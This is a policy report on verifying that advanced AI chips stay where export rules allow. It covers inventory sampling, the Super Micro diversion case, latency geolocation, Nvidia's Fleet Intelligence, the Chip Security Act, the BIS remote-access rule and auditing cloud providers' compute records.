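The number 59 comes from the same formula as the samples of paper records. Suppose a fraction *f* of the chips is missing and an inspector picks *n* chips at random from the inventory. Each pick has a chance of 1 − *f* of being present, so the chance that all of them are present is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore

*1 − (1 − f)^n*

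For 95 percent confidence of finding at least one missing chip, (1 − *f*)^*n* must be 0.05 or less, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *f*). If 5 percent of the chips are missing, the inspector needs 59 checks (58.4 rounded up). If 1 percent are missing, the inspector needs 299.

An empty slot is easy to recognise, but a replica may not be. If the inspector recognises a false item with probability *d*, the chance of finding one falls to 1 − (1 − *df*)^*n*. With 5 percent of the items false and *d* at one in five, 59 checks succeed only about 45 percent of the time:

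*1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.05)^59 = 1 − 0.99^59 ≈ 0.45*

The table gives the number of checks needed for 95 percent confidence at the Johor site.

| Share of chips missing or false | Number out of 10,000 | Checks if inspectors recognise every case | Checks if they recognise one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 1,497 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 598 | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site unless the site is small. Fifty-nine checks are enough for either 10,000 or 100,000 chips. At a site with 100 chips, five of them missing, 45 are enough because the inspector never picks the same chip twice.

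How the inspector picks the chips matters more. Each of Tarnwick's servers holds eight chips, and anyone who diverts chips will probably take whole servers. Checking all eight chips in a server therefore gives little more information than checking one, so the inspector should check one chip in each of 59 servers. If it takes 20 minutes to find, open and test a server, the job takes about 20 hours. Checking 59 chips in neighbouring servers would be quicker but could easily miss an empty row at the other end of the hall.

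An operator with two sites might also show inspectors the same chips twice by moving them between visits. Inspectors can prevent this by visiting both sites on the same day or by recording the identity of each chip they test and looking for duplicates.

An inspector who finds no chips missing has to report how large a shortfall the sample could have detected. If 100 of the Johor chips, or 1 percent, were gone, 59 checks would all find their chips in place 55 percent of the time. After 59 such checks, the inspector can reasonably rule out a loss of 500 chips but not a loss of 100, which would be worth $2.7 million at the reported Chinese price of an H200.

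### The Super Micro indictment

Prosecutors' allegations in the Super Micro case show why the chance of recognising a false item matters. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the direction of three men: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and director of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of the servers went to China without a licence between late April and mid-May 2025.

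Prosecutors say the men set out thousands of replicas in place of the missing servers, including some for an August 2025 audit by the server maker's own compliance staff. Prosecutors also say some of the same replicas were set out again for a Commerce Department inspection. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates the later staging to December 2025 and adds that Sun allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer.

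Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 and will be sentenced in September 2027. Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Sun's plea doesn't prove the charges against the other two men. Super Micro is not a defendant and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme.

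Other governments are investigating too. Singapore said in November that Super Micro had given its investigators only limited cooperation, which the company disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* (2026). In August, Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping forge documents for illegal server exports. They reportedly included two Super Micro employees and a senior Nvidia manager, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica. If those charges are true, some of the sellers' employees helped deceive their own companies' compliance teams.

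An inspector who only reads labels will almost never recognise a good replica, and a larger sample won't help. Attestation by a running chip is much stronger evidence, because a replica doesn't have the secret key needed to sign the inspector's random number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a quick screen and attestation as confirmation. If good replicas hide a 5 percent shortfall, an inspector who reads 59 labels but has time to switch on only 12 of the machines has about a 46 percent chance of finding it, nearly the same as in the one-in-five example.

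Attestation is harder in a warehouse, where servers are boxed and unpowered. The inspector could choose a few boxes and have them taken to a data centre for testing, keeping them in sight throughout. The inspector should disconnect each server from outside networks during the test. Otherwise the server could pass the random number to a genuine chip in another country and return that chip's signature.

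Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas. This supports using fixed cameras, despite their lower rating, because an inspector who arrives by appointment sees only the finished arrangement.

### Finding a chip by the delay in its reply

Attestation shows which chip is replying, and the reply time can show the chip's maximum distance. The method needs a *landmark*, a trusted server at a known location.

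1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. Nobody could have prepared the reply in advance, because the number is new.
4. The landmark subtracts the shortest time in which the chip could have signed, then works out how far a signal could have travelled there and back in the time left.

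*greatest distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − signing time) ÷ 2*

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond through optical fibre. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from one of the Johor chips after 3 milliseconds, and the chip needs at least 1 millisecond to sign. The chip is then at most

*200 × (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 200 km*

from the landmark. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 39 milliseconds. The chip can't be in Shanghai, but it could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, all of which have territory within 200 km. More landmarks would narrow the area. The method works best when the permitted and forbidden places are far apart, and would struggle to tell Hong Kong from neighbouring Shenzhen.

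A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. If the Johor chip took 40 milliseconds to reply, it might be in China, or its signal might have taken an indirect route through a busy network. The checker should repeat the test from other landmarks, then ask for a video walkthrough if the replies stay slow.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could make a chip seem closer than it is by using unusually fast private lines. This would fool a checker who converts delay to distance using typical internet speeds. The checker can avoid this by assuming the highest speed that physics allows. In the example, using the speed of light in a vacuum would extend the limit to 300 km, which still falls far short of China. The checker also needs to assume the fastest possible signing time, because if an owner made the chip sign in half a millisecond, the true limit in fibre would be 250 km instead of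 200.

Assuming the maximum speed doesn't help if someone takes over a landmark and falsifies its timings, or copies a chip's key onto a machine in Johor. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say protection against physical tampering still needs research, especially against state attackers. They also see a benefit for honest owners, who could cheaply prove that they still have their chips.

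Researchers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100. The estimated running cost is small for the industry, since even $12.5 million a year would buy only about 460 H200s in China. If the landmarks served only Tarnwick's million chips, they would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip a year.

The main gap in using signal delay to locate chips is the period before they are installed. A chip in a crate or a warehouse has no power or network connection, so it can't respond to a location check, and a smuggler who diverts it on the way to the data centre won't trigger an alarm. Signal delay could not have located the servers in the Super Micro case while they were supposedly in storage, or the thousands of chips that Nvidia said Megaspeed was storing.

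A checker can still learn something from a chip that doesn't reply if there is a deadline for its first reply. Without a deadline, an owner could keep claiming that a smuggled chip was in storage. BIS might require every exported chip to answer a landmark within 90 days of delivery and at least once a month afterwards. Some chips would miss the deadline because a building wasn't finished on time or a part had failed, and owners could show those chips to an inspector.

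### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already sells its customers a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, that can do part of this job, though NVIDIA (2026) describes it mainly as a way to keep large numbers of chips running well. A small program on each server measures the chips' power draw, temperature, utilization and memory traffic, and reports faults. It also checks that drivers match across the fleet and that nobody has altered the firmware, the chips' built-in software. Nvidia has been developing a way to estimate the chips' location from this data and from network delays, according to *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

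Fleet Intelligence works with Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but includes attestation only for the last two, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The service therefore offers no cryptographic proof of identity for the H200, the Hopper chip at the centre of the January 2026 export rule.

Accounts differ on who sees the data. Nvidia says the program sends telemetry to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, where customers view it on a dashboard. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concludes that Nvidia can see when chips appear in forbidden regions. Korea JoongAng Daily cites a TechCrunch report that the software doesn't give data directly to Nvidia and can't find smuggled chips by itself. Tom's Hardware also reports that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive every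 customer's location data.

These accounts could all be partly right if Nvidia stores the data but has promised not to look at some of it without the customer's permission. An auditor would need to read the customer contracts and the access logs. Nvidia can use the service to notice diversion only if it can look at the data, and in that case regulators may fairly ask what it saw and when.

Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026). By Huang's count, Nvidia had shipped about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell packages outside China by October 2025, and 100,000 is about 1.4 percent of that. The share must be lower now, because Nvidia has sold another year's worth of chips since then. For comparison, customs records showed that Megaspeed alone imported 136,000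 chips.

The covered chips are also a poor sample of the rest. Customers installed the software by choice. Jacobs points out that operators can decline it, and a company hiding chips has an obvious reason to decline. Even if all 100,000 chips were in the right place, we could infer little about the other 98 or 99 percent.

Nvidia has since begun to make the service compulsory for some buyers. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which get preferred access to chips. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to neoclouds outside the United States, alongside its new compliance posts. It also promised to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

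How well this works will depend on details that Nvidia has not announced. TecnoAndroid notes that the company gave no timetable and didn't explain how it would verify locations during an audit. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026), Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse. Its strongest penalty would be to stop supplying them, but it would then lose sales. The requirement also doesn't cover chips that a reseller sells to a buyer that isn't a neocloud, or says it isn't.

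A neocloud could also comply only in part, for example by installing the software on 8,000 of the 10,000 chips it bought. To catch this, someone would have to compare the dashboard with delivery records from Nvidia and the server makers, and neither Nvidia nor BIS has said who will do that.

Nvidia is the natural company to build such a tool because it designs the chips and controls the keys inside them, but it would lose sales if the tool exposed a large customer. Nvidia has published the code for the program that runs on the servers, so outsiders can check what it collects, but not what happens to the data in Nvidia's cloud or whether someone there has removed an awkward entry.

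BIS could depend less on Nvidia, without building a rival system, by running a few landmarks of its own and sending its own random numbers to a sample of chips. Nvidia would still have to vouch for which key belongs to which chip, but it would no longer choose the chips or control the timing and results. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the chip makers run the landmarks, which is simpler but leaves the seller in charge of the measurement.

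### Nvidia's case against compulsory tracking

Nvidia has long resisted government requirements for tracking in its hardware. "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products," it said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* (2026). In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued on the company's blog that built-in backdoors and kill switches would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. He distinguished these from optional, owner-controlled software. Fleet Intelligence belongs in the second group, since customers install it themselves and it can't switch off a chip.

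The security argument against kill switches is strong. A government order to build them in would be a serious mistake if an attacker could use them to disable every chip in a hospital's or a bank's data centre. The security argument against location checks is weaker, because a chip that signs a random number reveals little beyond its identity and rough distance. Foreign buyers may still object to American hardware that reports to the US government, and some might buy Chinese chips instead. Nvidia has a commercial interest in making this argument, but buyers could still lose trust.

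In March 2026, Nvidia's trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the tracking requirements in a proposed law, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

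The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own software make it hard to call the basic method infeasible. It is fairer to call it untested, because no one has published a large trial against an owner who wants to hide where the chips are and controls the building, the network and the servers. A system that works for owners who want to prove where their chips are may fail against such an owner.

### The Chip Security Act

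The bill would leave much of this choice to the Commerce Department. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that the committee's version would give Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for diversion, as far as practicable, using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law.

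The bill's text is looser than the summary given by Senator Elizabeth Warren, a supporter, who described it as tagging every chip that leaves the country. Newsroom America lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals as ways to comply. A company attestation is a statement signed by a firm, not a cryptographic reply from a chip, so if Commerce accepted attestations alone, it would again be relying on the seller's or owner's word.

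Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Operators could then prepare for each visit. Her objection fits the Super Micro allegations, in which the replicas were ready before the inspectors arrived. Commerce could fix this in its regulations, since periodic inspections can still take place on random dates.

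The bill would also require chip makers to share credible information about possible diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* (2026). But they can share only what they learn, so this duty would do little to make them look for missing chips unless Commerce also required them to check.

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act with few changes. Congress still has to pass the act, which it has done every year for half a century, and the administration could lobby for changes. If the bill is enacted in December with the committee's deadline intact, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

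## Checking how much computing a cloud provider has sold, and to whom

A location check can't show whether a company in Shanghai is using a chip in Johor over the internet. A checker needs the cloud provider's records to find that out and to learn how much work the chip does. Since November 2026, US export rules have depended on what those records contain.

### The remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows the data centre gives, or will give, "covered" companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

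*BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) points out that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. The article also calculates how much hardware exceeds the threshold.

| Hardware | TPP each | Number needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
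| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has withdrawn, would have let a customer buy more than twice that amount each year without a licence.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold as written doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A covered company that rents 800 H100s for a day exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though it gets about 320 times as many accelerator-hours.

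BIS was less clear about whether to combine the computing sold to different covered companies. The rule's introduction refers to computing for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If ten covered companies each rent 100 H100s from one data centre, none exceeds the threshold alone, but together they have 15.8 million TPP. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the count as the access that covered companies receive at a data centre, which suggests combining them. A provider should keep both individual and combined totals until BIS settles the point.

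The count also adds together the computing at *linked data centres*. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers sites whose networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". Suppose the operator of the Johor data centre has two other sites, and at each of the three it rents the same Chinese company 500 chips made by Tarnwick, the invented seller. Each site provides 8 million TPP, so if the sites are linked, the total is 24 million.

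Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to covered companies from the rest. That may be a sensible way to comply, but a checker couldn't confirm from a list of buildings that the sites are separate. The checker would also need the network diagrams and the settings of the software that assigns jobs to chips.

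According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the control also applies when a customer isn't itself covered but is training models for a covered company, helping to train them or supplying models to it. The control would cover a consultancy in Singapore that rents 1,000 chips to build a model for a Chinese client, and the provider might never hear of the client.

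BIS excluded computing used only for *commercial recommender systems*, which choose the products or videos people see on shopping sites and social networks. Greenberg Traurig explains that the exclusion doesn't cover a system that generates text, images, software or other new content, even if it also makes recommendations. The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS, but the report will be hard to check because the same chips can do both kinds of work. A retailer could rank products on 5,000 chips by day and train a language model on them at night, and its bills would look the same as if it had only ranked products.

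### Existing services and earlier years

A data centre that was already providing this much computing to covered companies before 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. An auditor should get a copy of the customer list as it stood on 19 November. Without it, an operator could pass off a new Chinese customer as an old one.

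If a data centre later starts serving covered companies, BIS treats the change as a transfer of the chips that needs its own licence, even though the chips haven't moved. Whoever has the chips must get this licence, including an operator that took no part in importing them. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn their buyers of this requirement, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). WilmerHale found no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies.

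BIS also says that a 2023 control already required a licence for chips going to a data centre where a covered company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50 percent of total computing. A data centre can meet one test but not the other. A Chinese customer with 4,000 of the 10,000 chips in Johor has 64 million TPP but only 40 percent of the site's computing. At a small data centre with 700 Tarnwick chips, a customer with 400 has only 6.4 million TPP but 57 percent of the computing.

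The result of the older test also depends on whether "total compute" means installed chips or rented ones. If the small data centre had installed 1,000 chips and rented out 700, the customer's 400 would be 40 percent of the installed chips and 57 percent of the rented ones. BIS asks companies that broke the older rule to disclose it voluntarily, so a provider may have to reconstruct three years of these percentages.

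Lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority to do all of this. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing over the internet was not subject to export rules. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it this power but that Congress has not passed. BIS calls the new rule "a logical extension of existing controls". That is most convincing for new sales, since BIS has long restricted exports based on how the buyer will use them. It is less convincing for a foreign operator that bought its chips lawfully and has only changed customers.

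### What the supplier has to ask

US rules used to give chip sellers a reason not to find out who used their chips. The November rule weakens that reason. If a data centre can't or won't give a supplier enough information about how it checks its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. The checks must cover indirect ownership, so that a Chinese company can't escape the rule by spinning off a subsidiary. The January rule on exports to China also requires the buyer to screen its remote users.

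The supplier still depends on the data centre's own account. A provider could give the supplier an excellent screening policy but leave one customer off its list. Only the provider knows some of the facts the rule depends on, and a few may be known only to its customers. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) distinguishes the customer who signs the contract from whoever ultimately benefits.

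| Fact | Who knows it | What a checker could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Who rents the chips | Provider | Bank payments |
| Who owns the customer | Customer, and the provider if it asked | Company registers |
| How many chips each customer can use | Provider and customer | Contracts and bills from both sides |
| Whether sites are linked | Provider | Telecoms companies' records of leased lines |
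| Whom the customer is working for | Customer | The customer's own contracts |
| What the chips are computing | Customer, and the provider in part | Telemetry and samples of the work |

### Auditing the provider's allocations

Because BIS counts access, an audit should start with *provisioned* computing, meaning the chips a provider has made available to each customer, whether or not the customer uses them. The main record is the allocation log, in which the provider's scheduling software stores the times when it assigned each chip to an account and when it took the chip back. As with shipments, the auditor should watch the provider export the log and should keep a copy that the provider can't change.

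The auditor then compares the log with the bills. If a chip in the log has no bill, the customer may be on a free trial or paying through another company. A bill that matches no chip in the log could be for a deposit or an invented sale. The auditor also has to check what each log entry counts, because operators can divide some Nvidia chips into as many as seven parts and rent them separately. A log of 7,000 allocations might describe only 1,000 chips.

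Next, the auditor groups the accounts by owner. Suppose three customers in Johor each rent 300 Tarnwick chips, or 4.8 million TPP. They have different names and addresses, but all three bills are paid from one bank account in Shanghai. If they share a Chinese parent, their combined 14.4 million TPP is over the threshold. The payment records don't prove common ownership, since an agent might pay for several clients, but the auditor can use them to decide which company registers to search.

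Finally, the auditor checks whether the hours add up to what the site could have supplied. The Johor site has 10,000 chips, so it could have supplied 7.2 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month.

| Step | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|
| Installed capacity (10,000 chips × 720 hours) | 7,200,000 |
| Subtract hours billed to customers | −5,400,000 |
| Subtract the operator's own testing and development | −300,000 |
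| Subtract repairs | −360,000 |
| Subtract hours logged as unsold | −900,000 |
| Unexplained | 240,000 |

The 240,000 unexplained hours could come from 333 chips running all month, which is 5.3 million TPP and below the BIS threshold, but they could also come from 800 chips running for twelve and a half days, which is 12.8 million TPP. The auditor therefore has to reconcile the log hour by hour as well as for the month.

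Checking a large provider requires much greater precision. If it has 200,000 linked Tarnwick chips, the 751 needed to exceed the threshold are less than 0.4 percent of the total. Its records could agree to within 1 percent, which would satisfy most accountants, and still omit a customer with 2,000 chips.

An operator that wanted to hide a customer would probably record that customer's hours as "unsold", since no one expects a bill for an idle chip. The auditor can pick some of these hours at random and ask for the chips' power readings to check that they were idle. The auditor also has to get the installed total from a source other than the scheduling software, such as the identity checks already described, because an operator could leave a row of servers out of the scheduler.

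### Hours reserved, billed and used

Suppose one of the Johor customers reserves 1,000 chips for the month. It pays for every hour, but its jobs run only part of the time, and even then they don't reach the chips' peak speed.

| What is measured | Amount | Who would ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity reserved | 1,000 chips, or 16 million TPP | Export officials |
| Hours billed | 720,000 | Investors |
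| Hours with a job running | 600,000 | The customer's engineers |
| Work done, at 40 percent utilization | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP | AI regulators |

If this customer is a covered company, the reservation puts it over the BIS threshold on the natural reading of "access", even if it never runs a job. A checker who applied the 40 percent to all billed hours would get about 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP, overstating the work by a fifth.

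### From hours to FLOP

To estimate how much work a training job did, a checker multiplies four numbers:

*FLOP = peak speed × utilization × seconds × chips*

Suppose a developer trains a model on 30,000 H100s for 90 days. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 90 days is 7.776 million seconds. If the chips ran at peak speed the whole time, they would perform about 2.31 × 10^26 FLOP.

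| Assumed utilization | Calculation | Work done |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 × 2.31 × 10^26 | 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 40% | 0.4 × 2.31 × 10^26 | 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 50% | 0.5 × 2.31 × 10^26 | 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP |

The job crosses 10^26 at a utilization of about 43 percent, so an assumption made in good faith could put it on either side of the threshold, as in the earlier EU example.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses that threshold. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect in January 2027. The EU's threshold is 10^25, so this job would exceed it at any of the three rates.

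Neither state law specifies how accurate the count must be. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let developers use any method they judge accurate to within 30 percent, as long as they document their assumptions. With that margin, an estimate of 9.2 × 10^25 could reflect a true count anywhere from 6.5 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26. The estimate would satisfy the Commission's guidelines but wouldn't show whether the California law applied.

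The developer can reduce the uncertainty by counting operations from the model's design. For a standard language model, the approximation is

*FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text that the model learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes the token and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the parameter.

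Meta published enough about its Llama 3.1 model to compare the two methods. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also reported using 30.8 million H100-hours. At peak speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, so average utilization was about 35 percent. Meta's engineers had measured 38 to 43 percent for the main training setups. Restarts and other work included in the reported hours may explain the difference. A checker who assumed 43 percent utilization for all the hours would have overestimated the training compute by nearly a quarter.

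The hours also don't show which number format the developer used. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the 90-day job at 40 percent of that higher peak would come to 1.85 × 10^26 FLOP. A provider that knows only the hours can't supply the format or the utilization, but it can confirm the number of chips and the dates, which would expose a developer that declared 20,000 chips instead of 30,000.

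### Compute accounting

A developer can report one training run accurately and leave out another. *Compute accounting* is a proposed way to detect such omissions. The operator declares every job, and a checker verifies that the declared jobs took place as described. Those jobs must also add up to nearly all the computing that the chips could have done. If they do, the chips had little capacity left for an undeclared job.

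The time an undeclared job would need to reach 10^25 FLOP depends on the size of the site. If declared jobs account for 90 percent of the chip time in Johor, an undeclared job using the other 10 percent at 40 percent utilization would need almost ten months. At a site with 200,000 chips, a job using the same share would need about two weeks.

An operator could also hide a job without leaving a gap in the log, by declaring that its other jobs ran more slowly than they did. If a job ran at 40 percent utilization and the operator declared 30 percent, a quarter of the declared time would be free for the hidden job. The checker therefore has to find out how fast the declared job should run, perhaps by running part of it on similar machines.

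Repeated operations make this harder. Engineers often have chips recalculate intermediate results to save memory, which can add about a third to the operations in a training run. They also repeat work after a machine fails. A dishonest operator could exaggerate this repetition in its records to account for more chip time. It could also compute a result once, copy it, and claim that the chips computed it twice. A checker who looked only at results would miss this, because the copy would also be correct.

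To check that a declared training run is real, a checker can run samples of it again:

1. During training, the developer saves regular snapshots of the model, along with a record of the data it used between them.
2. It gives the checker a cryptographic fingerprint of each snapshot at the time, so that it can't change the snapshots later without the change showing.
3. The checker picks some of the intervals at random, starts from the snapshot at the beginning of each, and repeats the training on the recorded data.
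4. The checker compares the result with the next snapshot.

Chips round off numbers, and the order of the operations affects the rounding, so the results won't match exactly unless the developer has prepared for this. The checker has to allow small differences, but not ones large enough to hide different work.

The sample size comes from the same formula as for missing chips, so checking 59 intervals gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false interval if 5 percent are false. If the developer divided the run into 1,000 equal intervals, repeating 59 would take 5.9 percent of the original computing. With 10,000 intervals it would take 0.59 percent, but the developer would have to store ten times as many snapshots. For a model with 400 billion parameters, at 12 bytes each, one snapshot takes 4.8 terabytes and 10,000 take 48,000 terabytes.

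Re-running the declared training shows that it would produce the declared model, but not that the chips spent all the declared time on it. To check how the chips spent that time, the checker needs evidence from the machines while they run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) sets out six largely independent approaches that governments could combine. One uses security features built into the chips, which could sign a record of the chips' activity. Two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, which could record network traffic or take physical measurements such as power draw. The other three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes.

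Combining them helps because an operator would have to defeat several at once. Falsified chip records would not match the network traffic, and an engineer who knew about a secret job could report it even if the equipment missed it. But Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent. They were also considering agreements between states, whose governments might accept monitoring that a commercial cloud customer would refuse.

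| Method | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Allocation logs and bills | In routine use for charging customers |
| Checks on data centres' customers | Part of US export rules since 19 November |
| Power metering | In routine use for billing, and Malaysia plans to require disclosure |
| Chip telemetry | In use for maintenance, and Nvidia is making it compulsory for neoclouds outside the US |
| FLOP estimates | Developers need them to apply EU and California thresholds |
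| Re-running samples of training | Researchers have tried it on small models |
| Compute accounting across a data centre | Proposed |
| Monitoring devices on network cables | Proposed |
| Pooling customer data between providers | Proposed |

### What power meters and telemetry add

A power meter can show whether chips logged as idle were working. Suppose the Johor logs show 5 million chip-hours of work in the month and 2.2 million idle chip-hours. If a chip draws 0.8 kilowatts when working and 0.1 when idle, the chips use 4.22 gigawatt-hours. Doubling that to cover the rest of the building's electricity use gives an expected meter reading of 8.44 gigawatt-hours.

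But the doubling is only a rule of thumb. If the true multiple were 2.2, perhaps because of a hot month, the meter would show 9.28 gigawatt-hours. A checker who assumed a multiple of two would attribute the extra electricity to about 840 hidden chips running all month, or 13.4 million TPP. An operator that had hidden 840 chips could blame the weather for the same reading. A checker therefore can't use a meter for the whole building to enforce the BIS threshold at a site this size. Meters on each rack would work much better because they exclude the electricity used for cooling.

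The pattern of power use can also help distinguish training from answering users' questions. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so their power draw rises and falls together. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3. When chips answer users' questions, their power draw tends to follow the time of day. An operator could disguise either pattern with batteries or dummy work, and neither pattern identifies the customer.

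Telemetry from the chips is more detailed, but some of its terms are easy to misread. In Nvidia's standard monitoring tool, "GPU utilization" is the share of time the chip was doing any work. A chip can show 100 percent while performing a small fraction of its peak operations, so a checker who put that figure into the FLOP formula could overstate the work many times over. Other counters measure how busy the chip's arithmetic units are and give a better estimate.

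Software on the server usually collects these readings, and whoever controls the server may be able to alter them. Some customers rent whole machines and install their own software, so the provider may see little beyond power and network traffic. Telemetry might help distinguish a recommender from a language model, since traditional recommenders spend much of their time looking up data in memory. But newer recommenders use designs closer to language models, so a checker should treat an unusual reading as a reason to ask about the job.

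### Asking the customers

Accountants often write to a company's customers to confirm what they owe, and an auditor could similarly ask a cloud provider's customers how much computing they bought and used. Each customer has its own contract, bills and job logs. If a provider tells investors that a customer used 720,000 accelerator-hours and the customer's logs show 600,000, the provider has probably counted reserved hours as use. The auditor should choose which customers to ask and contact them directly, so that the provider can't coach them or supply a false address.

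Asking customers to confirm the provider's sales works best when the two sides have conflicting interests. A customer that pays by the hour has no reason to confirm hours it didn't get. But a Chinese company that the provider is serving unlawfully will want to hide the sale as much as the provider does. To find customers missing from the provider's list, the auditor has to start with other records, such as payments into the provider's bank account or the internet addresses that connect to its servers. Internet addresses are weak evidence on their own, because a customer in Shanghai can route its connection through Singapore.

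When a customer divides its work among several cloud providers, no single provider can see the total. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers. Each supplies 11.1 million TPP, so if their data centres aren't linked, none appears to need a licence. Together they supply 110.8 million TPP. Spreading one training run over ten sites would slow it down, but the company could run ten separate jobs without that problem. If the company connected the sites itself, they might count as linked, and the providers might not know.

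Providers could detect this by pooling their figures. Each would send a clearing house the registration number of each customer's ultimate parent company and the number of chips the customer rented, and the clearing house would add up the chips for each parent. Competitors may have good legal reasons not to show each other their sales, so the clearing house should return only a warning when a total passes the limit.

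The providers could also replace the registration numbers with cryptographic fingerprints before sending them. They would have to mix in a secret key that the clearing house doesn't have, because otherwise it could calculate the fingerprint of every registered company and look for matches. Even with the key, the scheme would fail if two providers identified different parents for the same customer.

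### Keeping customers' work confidential

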